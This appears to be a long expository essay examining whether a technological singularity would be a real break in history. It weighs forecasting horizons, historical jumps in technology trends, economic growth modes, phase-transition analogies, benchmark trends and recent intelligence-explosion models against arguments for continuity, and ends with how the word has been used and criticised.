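Forecasters end up able to foresee only a very short time ahead, but they can eventually see past any given date. On a hyperbolic curve with ε = 1, they can never see past the singular date while the curve lasts. A forecaster who can foresee three doublings always sees seven-eighths of the remaining time before that date, and one who can foresee ten sees all but about a thousandth of it. A fixed date that forecasts can't pass therefore requires either growth of this kind, which physical limits would stop, or a single event such as the arrival of the first superhuman mind.

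The event horizon of a black hole is a poor comparison for a limit on prediction. A black hole's mass fixes the size of its horizon, at about three kilometres from the centre for each solar mass. No signal from inside ever reaches an observer who stays outside, however much that observer knows and however long they wait. How far ahead a forecaster can predict depends on what they know, and the limit moves forward with time. People in 2026 know things that nobody could have predicted in 2000, and specialists in 2000 could predict further ahead in their own fields than other people could.

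The horizon at sea is a better comparison. From two metres above the water it is about five kilometres away, from the top of a 32-metre mast it is about twenty, and it moves with the ship. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer and a changing position. Michael Lorrey argued on the list that the singularity will therefore always be in the future, and Kelly later made a similar argument.

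Vinge agreed that people who became more than human would be right to see the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred the word "singularity", partly because the change might be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also thought "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side, whereas someone changed that much might not be the same person, just as it would be odd to call a child an enhanced embryo. This second reason applies only to people who are transformed, because unmodified observers remain who they were.

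Kurzweil used the event horizon to reach a milder conclusion than Vinge's. In *The Six Epochs*, he argued that people have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one, and that we can likewise reach useful conclusions about life after the singularity, though seeing past the horizon is difficult. He was less consistent in the chat with Vinge, where he said that "by definition" we cannot describe processes whose intelligence exceeds our own, but later repeated his prediction that superintelligences would serve unenhanced humans.

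### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasters have often been badly wrong about AI in recent years. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13% of them by June 2022, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with exceptional forecasting records put the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores in July 2025.

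AI researchers have also revised their longer forecasts sharply. In a survey of 2,778 of them in late 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060.

Earlier enthusiasts made the opposite mistake. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he could produce superhuman technological ability within five years if he had a project the size of the Manhattan Project and a computer as powerful as a brain, but he never got the resources to test this.

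These were mostly mistakes about dates rather than failures of imagination. The forecasters of 2022 could imagine a machine that wins mathematics medals, since the question described one. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, had made this distinction on the Extropians list. He wrote that science-fiction writers are supposed to get the future wrong, and are in trouble only when they can't project at all. However, forecasting records overstate how well people can imagine the future, because they leave out every development that nobody thought to ask about.

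Some older forecasts may turn out roughly right about what machines will be able to do but wrong about how they get there. In 2002, Kurzweil expected that researchers would fully reverse-engineer the human brain by 2029, and that this would give machines the brain's abilities. Machines have since acquired many of those abilities by training on human writing and other data, while most of the brain remains poorly understood.

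Vinge was more accurate about how the singularity might come about. In 1998, he suggested watching how people built very large systems. He expected progress to stall if they kept engineering software in the ordinary way. But if they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms borrowed from animals. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing out step by step, fit his description of these methods fairly well, and they took over much of AI research in the 2010s.

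None of this tests Vinge's argument directly, because people did most of the inventing. But it does show that forecasters can be wrong by decades even when no superhuman minds are involved.

### A farmer of 1700

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument about ordinary human inventors in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). New knowledge changes history, but nobody can predict today what people will first discover tomorrow, because that would mean knowing it already. So nobody can predict the course of history. Popper added that some social forecasts are still possible, such as economic predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. If his argument is right, an unpredictable future is not enough to distinguish a singularity from the rest of history.

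An English farmer in 1700 who tried to foresee the present would have been right that people still marry, pay taxes and quarrel over inheritances. He would not have foreseen that machines would do most of the farm work, or that people would talk to each other across oceans. This example is a problem for Vinge's critics too. Newton had already published his laws of motion, and physics, economics and natural selection all constrained the next three centuries. But knowing about those constraints would hardly have helped the farmer, because even after ruling out many futures, they left far too many possible.

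Suppose we bring him to 2026. He would be enormously shocked, and might well say that history had broken. But within days he could learn to telephone someone, and he could understand a vaccine against smallpox, a disease he knew well. Learning how a transistor works would take him years of schooling, as it does anyone else. He would need time and teachers, but nothing suggests that he would need a different brain to understand a world he had completely failed to predict.

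Sullivan expected the same to hold for superhuman minds. He wrote that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, but that whatever happens will very likely be explainable to us. He reasoned that a person with enough time and memory can carry out any computation a machine can. He accepted that a detailed understanding might be out of date by the time we reached it.

Being able to carry out a computation does not guarantee understanding it. A language model that uses a hundred billion stored numbers for each word does roughly two hundred billion steps of arithmetic to produce that word. A person doing one step a second would need about 6,000 years to repeat them by hand, and might still have no idea why the model produced that word.

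Vinge rejected comparisons like the farmer. He compared the gap between superhuman minds and people to the gap between people and animals, or even more primitive things, rather than the gap between a technical and a pre-technical human society. Schooling could not close such a gap, just as it could not teach a dog how a transistor works. If he is right, unmodified humans could watch the results of superhuman work for centuries and never understand the explanations. Kurzweil wrote that any change would be comprehensible to someone, though that someone might be a superintelligence. His remedy is again enhancement, which is little help to people who decline it.

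Board games offer some evidence, because machines have been far better than people at them for years. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators at first thought one of its moves might be a mistake. Professionals later learned from studying the machines' play. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves from 71 years of professional Go. They found that the quality of human decisions had changed little for decades and then improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared.

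Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from inside the chess program AlphaZero, found chess positions that illustrated them, and gave these to four top grandmasters as puzzles. All four did better on similar positions after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. So people can sometimes understand a superhuman player's ideas after the fact.

But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts were among the best players in the world. The researchers also kept only concepts they could first teach to another chess program, so we don't know how much of what AlphaZero had learned would have been beyond the grandmasters.

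## What would count as a real discontinuity

Whether people could learn from superhuman minds depends partly on people themselves. If the singularity is a real break in history, it should also show up in records that anyone can examine. It could appear as an infinite value, a sudden jump, a lasting change in the rate of growth, or a phase transition, such as water turning to steam. Each of these can be tested for, but the results depend on the observer to different degrees.

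The strictest criterion is an infinite value. Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and nothing in the historical record meets that definition. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is hard to meet even in theory. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a growth curve can become vertical only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. The model by Bellina and colleagues fails this condition because it moves in yearly steps.

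The result of this test depends on which clock is used, as the speed explosion showed, but not on the observer's brain. An unmodified human and an enhanced one would get the same result if both measured time in calendar years.

### Jumps counted in years

Jumps are more common. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts measured them by how many years early a development arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it adds 200 units, which would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the machine arrived 95 years early.

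AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump (AI Impacts, 2019), and by 2020 it had examined 38 trends. Ten events produced a jump equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier rate and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
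| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
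| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of this kind, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. The researchers had chosen trends where they suspected jumps, so jumps are probably less common in technology generally.

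The size of a jump depends heavily on what people measure. The 1858 telegraph needed 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so anyone who measured long messages would have found no jump.

The result also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing more like a hyperbola, with a singular date in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (When the singular date came, ships did not become infinitely large. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.)

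The size of a jump has little to do with whether people notice it. The Paris Gun, a German weapon that shot shells 25 miles into the air, was a large jump, but few people now remember it. People remember penicillin as a revolution, but AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in American deaths from syphilis, which earlier treatments had already begun to reduce.

Some jumps come from smooth progress that crosses a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew in 1903 at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liner reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes first needed a range of some 1,600 miles. By the time they had it, in 1919, they were about four times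 as fast as the liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record for Atlantic crossings on a single day. The jump would have surprised only somebody who followed Atlantic crossings but not aeroplanes.

### Changes in the rate of growth

Grace noticed that jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those fifteen, at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Sometimes the change of pace is clearer than the jump. Printing produced no convincing jump in the number of books in Western Europe, but the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

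Hanson applies the same test to the economic history of the whole world. He divides it into long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates of the doubling times, and the other figures in the table follow from them.

| Economy | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
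| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% | 4% |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | Tenfold |

Growth became about 280 times as fast with farming, then 60 times as fast again with industry. If a third change sped up growth by a factor between those two, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson suggested a doubling time of a month or perhaps a week.

The change to farming multiplied the growth rate by more than the change to industry did, but nobody could have noticed it as growth. A farming economy grew by 4% in fifty years, less than the effect of one good harvest. After the change to industry, a person could see growth within a few years. Whether a change in growth rate feels like a break therefore depends on how the doubling time compares with a human life, although the ratio, measured in calendar time, is the same for everyone.

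Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient figures leave it open whether history is a series of such modes or follows a single hyperbola. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if history is a series of modes, we should expect slower growth for now than under continuous acceleration, followed at some point by a new mode that could be much faster.

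### Boiling water

In theories of matter, a phase transition is a mathematical singularity. Physicists predict how water behaves by adding up a term e^(−E/kT) for every state the water can be in, where E is the energy of the state, T is the temperature and k is a constant. The resulting formula is singular at the boiling point, but only if the number of molecules is infinite. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, so the sum for a finite sample does too.

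The philosopher Craig Callender described the puzzle this creates in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (2001). Water boils in kettles, which hold finitely many molecules. But if boiling requires a singularity, and the theory allows one only in infinite samples, then water could never boil in a kettle. Callender argued that a real change of phase does not need a strict singularity, and that the infinite formula is a convenient idealisation.

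Robert Batterman, another philosopher of physics, replied in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2005) that the singularity is more than a convenience. He regards the change from liquid to vapour as a real physical discontinuity, which physicists can explain properly only with the infinite model. Jeremy Butterfield later accepted that the infinite limit explains the behaviour, but pointed out that very large finite samples already behave almost exactly as the limit predicts.

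A simplified calculation shows how close finite samples of water come to a true discontinuity. It assumes that a sample is always either all liquid or all vapour. With water's measured heat of vaporisation, the chance of finding vapour rises from 10% to 90% over about 125/N degrees, where N is the number of molecules. That range is a little over one degree for a hundred molecules and about 4 × 10⁻²¹ degrees for a gram of water, far less than any thermometer could detect.

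A break can be real even if every quantity stays finite and continuous. Boiling, for example, is strictly speaking a smooth change, but nobody says it is an illusion. This is the best defence of Kurzweil's paradox of a rupture without a discontinuity.

This defence has a limit, because a phase change such as boiling is abrupt for every practical observer. Even an observer who thought a million times faster than a person would see the water boil abruptly, after what felt like a longer wait. Kurzweil's rupture, by contrast, is supposed to appear to unmodified humans and disappear for enhanced ones.

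It is also hard to define a phase transition in technology. When a liquid boils, physicists know that temperature drives the transition and density changes, and they can check that the change gets sharper in larger samples. For technology, nobody has agreed on what drives the transition or what changes, and there is only one world economy to observe. Hutter calls the less spectacular possible outcome of faster computing a "phase transition", but he means a change in the economy's growth rate, so the physical term adds nothing to a test for that change.

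When water boils in a kettle, it goes from liquid to vapour through a phase transition, which is a real break. But if the pressure is raised above about 218 atmospheres along the way, water can get from the same liquid to the same vapour without boiling, because the two phases stop being distinct. Likewise, the difference between today's world and one run by superhuman machines doesn't show that people will pass through a break to get there.

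### The singularity that ended in 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened, that people call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the close of 1918. He found the usual features of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially, but even geniuses could not predict its course. Human life changed in disorienting ways, and the old limits of distance and time gave way. People fused with machines, and vast inhuman systems processed information. Shalizi counted the self-regulating market among those systems, according to the longer extract in The New Atlantis.

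The serious argument behind his joke is that anyone who defines the singularity by such features has to explain why the nineteenth century doesn't qualify. Judged by the tests above, that century had no infinite value, but it had several of the largest jumps in the AI Impacts list, and on Hanson's figures the rate of growth changed sixtyfold.

The change was slow for people in Britain, where industry began. Economic historians generally put growth in output per person between 1760 and 1830 at well under 1% a year. At half a percent a year, incomes rise by 28% in fifty years. The economic historian DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's point, divides the change into a century that opened up possibilities (1750–1870) and another that set the pattern of modern life (1870–2010). Hardly anybody lived through more than part of the change, but he thinks that even in the oldest professions, work today would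 be almost unrecognisable to our ancestors.

Societies that encountered industrial technology from outside felt its effects more suddenly. In July 1853 four American warships, two of them steamers, entered the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan's government fell within fifteen years. At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, an army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents in a few hours and lost about fifty of its own soldiers. European weapons had improved gradually over decades, but the Sudanese army faced the combined result in one morning, much as gradual improvement in aeroplanes produced a sudden jump in the Atlantic record.

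These cases support the idea that a smooth process can be a rupture for people outside it, but not that the rupture comes from having an unmodified brain, since everyone involved had one. The Japanese became insiders by learning. They opened their first railway in 1872, nineteen years after the steamers arrived, and were soon building industries of their own. People inside an industrial country could also be outsiders. English handloom weavers lost well over half their earnings in about thirty years as power looms replaced them.

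*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. This is true of most past transitions, but if institutions take fifty years to catch up, there was still a break, even if it was temporary. For the people who died at Omdurman, it was permanent.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

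In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used "singularity" to mean an acceleration in which economic growth passes 20% a year. He designed tests that could detect such a change before it is complete. The growth rate stays finite, and anyone with access to national statistics can look for the acceleration.

His argument depends on how easily computing can replace other things. Suppose the supply of computing grows by 50% a year and everything else by 1%. Overall growth is roughly the average of the two, weighted by spending. If computing gets 5% of spending, overall growth is about 3.5%. For overall growth to reach 20%, computing's share must be about 39%. When computing gets cheaper, its share rises if people use it to replace labour and other goods, but falls if they still need those other things as much as before. Cheaper food had the second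 effect, and farming is now a small part of rich economies although it is far more productive than it used to be.

Nordhaus therefore looked for signs that the share was rising and that growth was responding. Productivity growth should accelerate, for example, and a growing part of national income should go to owners of capital instead of workers. Most of the tests failed on American data, including the one for accelerating productivity. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that the crossing would be on the order of a century away.

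Nordhaus's data predate the AI boom. Repeating his tests now would probably change the investment figures the most. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a fraction of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. But investment is a cost, and it passes his more important tests only if faster productivity growth follows. So far, most executives say AI has made no difference to their firms' productivity. Growth of a few percent a year is also so far from 20% that the result of the main test is not in doubt, although his indicators were meant to give early warning and nobody knows how early.

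### A steady index and a sudden score

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many AI benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has been fairly steady since then. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and its successor GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra*), or about 16 points a year.

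ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), also from the foundation, reports 62.7% for Astra with the same standard software around the model. So the best like-for-like score rose more than a hundredfold in six months, while the index showed nothing unusual.

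By the AI Impacts method, even this is a small jump. From March to July the best score rose by about 7.4 points a month. At that rate it would have been about 40% when Astra appeared, so Astra's score came roughly three months early. A six-month record is too short for a reliable trend, but the calculation shows how a steep rise differs from a jump. The score also depends on how testers run the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI, which was 37 points higher with no change in the model.

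A smooth rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in the score on a task that has many steps and where one mistake means failure. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
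| 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.5%, the system goes from almost never completing the long task to completing it more often than not. This is close to the change on ARC-AGI-3, although the puzzles are scored differently, so the comparison is only an illustration. An engineer who records each step sees the error rate fall gradually from 5% to 0.5%, while a customer who needs the whole task done sees a useless system become a useful one.

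*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, makes a similar point about reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. It found that most of these leaps came from scoring rules that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer, and that rules that gave partial credit often produced smooth curves from the same models.

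"Mirage" is too strong as a general verdict, because many thresholds are real. An aeroplane bound for Ireland that covers only 95% of the Atlantic does not get its passengers there. But such a break depends on what the observer needs from the machine, so an enhanced person with the same need would see it too.

The smoothness of the index also depends on how it is built. Epoch's method assumes that each benchmark has its own threshold and that scores on it follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, then finds the ability levels that best fit all the scores together. This design removes sudden rises that come from a single benchmark. The index's points also have no natural unit, so stretching the top of the scale would turn the steady line into an accelerating one.

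Company secrecy can also produce jumps. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. If a company improved such a system every month and released it after two years, the public would see two years of progress in a day. Only outsiders would see a break, as in Kurzweil's picture, but here the outsiders would be everyone without access to the system.

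### The case for a break

The most authoritative recent case comes from Chan and colleagues, a group that includes AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Their paper, published in September 2026, avoids the word "singularity" and defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They describe this as a qualitative shift from the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years, so they are predicting a change in the growth rate.

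Chan and colleagues reason that once AI systems can do research as well as experts, companies could run a great many of them. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, a model used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of work. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, Chan and colleagues estimate between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers companies now employ. Better software would then make the AI researchers more numerous or more capable.

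Whether the loop accelerates depends on a number they call r. They write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labour, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. With research fully automated, they assume that E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it increases if r = λ/β is greater than one.

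Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging them gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

The same series would fit infinitely many doublings into about 19 months, so the tenfold pace arrives only two months before the formula fails. Chan and colleagues rule out infinitely many doublings because some problems must be solved in order and hardware speed is limited. They also accept that r must eventually fall below one. Their forecast depends on the formula holding until shortly before its singular date, but growth models of this type have been tested only at rates of a few percent a year.

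This threshold is the closest thing in the debate to a boiling point, and it doesn't depend on any observer. But crossing it need not be abrupt. With the same β, growth after ten doublings would be half as fast if r were 0.9 and twice as fast if r were 1.1. For several doublings, observers inside or outside the companies might not be able to tell which side of the threshold they were on.

The estimates of r are also uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below one. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly too, which may have made research labour look more productive than it was. A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much progress, even though larger teams usually duplicate some work. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be just under one. Chan and colleagues discuss most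 of these doubts, and say only that the evidence is preliminary and suggests an explosion is possible. They add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology as a whole very much.

### The case for continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which happens only as fast as people and organisations change. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories so that each machine could have its own motor.

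Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the Internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They claim that no sudden break occurs when AI passes some level of ability. They add that benchmarks overstate progress, since an exam tests what is easy to test rather than a lawyer's daily work. A leap like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would not contradict their claim, because it is an advance in method, and nobody's work changes until organisations have learned to rely on that method.

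This explains why Nordhaus's tests can fail while benchmark scores rise quickly. It is less convincing about progress within AI companies, where the developers are often also the users and adoption can take only days.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the feedback loop that is supposed to make machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this would require a long period of accelerating growth, and that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect the opposite, including that ideas become harder to find and bottlenecks remain. He also finds that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of the hypothesis mostly assume the growth they need to establish.

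Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant number of rating points, so exponential growth in hardware gave only linear growth in skill. The Epoch index has likewise risen in nearly a straight line, while the computing power used to train leading models grew severalfold each year.

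But whether a trend is linear depends on the scale, for chess ratings as much as for the index. The loop depends on how much extra research a gain in ability produces, and chess ratings don't measure that.

In the formula of Chan and colleagues, the pace of growth depends heavily on how much research labour each doubling of software quality adds. If labour rises in proportion to software quality, as they assume, growth is about 15 times as fast after ten doublings. If each doubling instead adds only as much labour as the company had at the start, the company has eleven times as much labour after ten doublings, but growth has slowed to about 3% of its original pace because improvements have become so much harder to find.

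Chan and colleagues call their assumption potentially questionable when better software makes each system more capable. It is much safer when better software makes systems cheaper to run, because halving the cost lets a company run twice as many copies. Thorstad's argument about intelligence doesn't apply to gains from running more copies, but his argument about bottlenecks does. The strongest case for a break therefore depends on the number of machine researchers and doesn't require any of them to become vastly more intelligent.

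The evidence so far is consistent with both views. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as an early stage of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it with the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Field found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers know more about the systems but also have more incentive to believe in them.

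The two views predict different measurements. At ten times the present pace, the Epoch index would gain 15 points in five weeks instead of a year, provided benchmarks hard enough to register the gain still existed and the companies published their results. Thorstad's argument implies that this acceleration will not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that it will and still expect productivity to grow at an ordinary rate for years afterwards. If both the index and productivity accelerated that much, unmodified and enhanced economists would see the break in the same data.

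## How the word has been used, criticised and abandoned

Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in 1993, and people have used it often since then, though not always with the same meaning. Economists can look for a break in their data without calling it a singularity, and Chan and colleagues predicted such a break without using the word.

### From superhuman minds to faster technology

Vinge used "singularity" to mean the arrival of minds more intelligent than people. According to Kelly's short history of the idea on The Technium, Kurzweil then applied the metaphor to technology in general, including genomics, telecommunications and commerce. Kurzweil also gave the singularity a date, based on a rough comparison of the processing power of neurons and transistors.

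Yudkowsky objected to this change early on. In June 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote on a mailing list that Kurzweil was helping people understand the singularity. Yudkowsky replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) that Kurzweil didn't understand it himself, and gave two examples. In the online chat with Vinge, Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the singularity wouldn't begin to tear "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. At a conference, Yudkowsky had asked him why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course.

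Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's singularity was "the ordinary progress of technology". In Kurzweil's picture, industry produces superhuman minds as it produces everything else, then continues at the same pace. Yudkowsky and Vinge used the word for whatever follows from superhuman intelligence, however that intelligence arises.

Kurzweil's answer about Moore's law has some basis. Each doubling in chip performance has needed about 15% more researchers than the last, so machine researchers might only keep the trend going. But at that rate, a millionfold increase in research effort would be enough for about a hundred more doublings, or two centuries of Moore's law. For the trend to continue unchanged, nearly all the extra effort would have to be wasted. The eleven-year gap between 2029 and 2040 is easier to defend, because factories, trials and customers could delay the effects of superhuman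 minds.

Yudkowsky's title implies that the word was originally Vinge's. But Ulam's 1958 sentence was about accelerating technology and changes in human life, and didn't mention superhuman minds. Kurzweil's use is arguably closer to Ulam's.

### The Singularity Institute and Bostrom

Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had helped to found in 2000. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, eleven years after his complaint. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before. The institute had agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations.

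The institute's official reason for changing its name was confusion between brands, not doubts about the idea, and its mission was still to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. But in its market research, researchers had also said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". In a forum thread called *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one commenter welcomed the change because the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

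Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014) because, he wrote, people had used it confusedly in many different senses and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument, which concerned the intelligence explosion and the prospect of machine superintelligence. He opened the book with the history of economic growth, but said he placed little weight on it and had stronger reasons for taking superintelligence seriously.

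Bostrom's choice of the word "superintelligence" separated how capable machines become from how quickly they get there. The word doesn't imply any particular speed, so he discussed speed in a separate chapter, where he distinguished a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries from a fast one lasting minutes, hours or days. Readers could then accept that superintelligence is possible and still doubt that it will arrive suddenly.

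### The Rapture comparison

"Millenarian" refers to the belief that a perfect age is about to begin. Other critics had already made the comparison more bluntly. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. Some Christians expect a Rapture in which Jesus returns and lifts believers into heaven without their having to die. Kelly found this almost identical to the hope that people who live until the 2040s will reach the singularity, and that superintelligence will then make their minds immortal.

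In the comparison with the Rapture, unmodified humans correspond to the unbelievers left behind on Earth. They are the people who decline enhancement in Kurzweil's singularity, though he expects the machines to look after them.

Robert Geraci, who studies religion, argued in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil share the main elements of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. In his view, they too feel alienated from the present world and expect a new one, where they will live in purified bodies. Eden lists the philosopher Diane Proudfoot among the critics who regard the singularity as a religious idea. In the title of her chapter on the hope of surviving as software, Proudfoot asks whether it is "science or faith".

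A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be true. Warnings about nuclear war sounded like Armageddon, but they described weapons that worked. Still, people might accept a forecast on weak evidence because it resembles a prophecy, which is a good reason to check it for wishful thinking. Kurzweil, for instance, would turn 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity. He replies that his predictions come from decades of data on computing. Those data can't establish that anyone will live forever, and Kelly argues that superintelligence might not bring immortality because, among other reasons, people's selves may be hard to transfer and intelligence alone may not be enough to prevent death.

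The religious comparison is therefore strongest against the promise of eternal life and has little force against Good's feedback loop, which does not promise salvation. Eden complained that such mockery "delegitimises the debate", because it lets people dismiss concern about AI as a cult without answering the arguments for it. He also blamed films such as *The Terminator*, because critics often attack their plots instead of what researchers have written.

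### Who uses the word now

Despite these objections, some of the most powerful people in AI have used the word freely since 2025. In January 2025 Altman posted that he was near the singularity but unsure on which side, the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reports. In June he published an essay on a gentle singularity. By July 2026 he was sure, telling a podcast that "we are now in the singularity", according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. He added that AI had advanced along an exponential curve with no single moment that marked the turning point, a description that keeps Kurzweil's smooth acceleration but drops the rupture.

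Musk uses the word more loosely, treating a large rise in one programmer's output as enough to justify it. In January 2026, David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, said that AI coding tools had let him finish more projects in one holiday than in the previous ten years. According to Kikar HaShabbat, Musk replied that 2026 was the year of the singularity.

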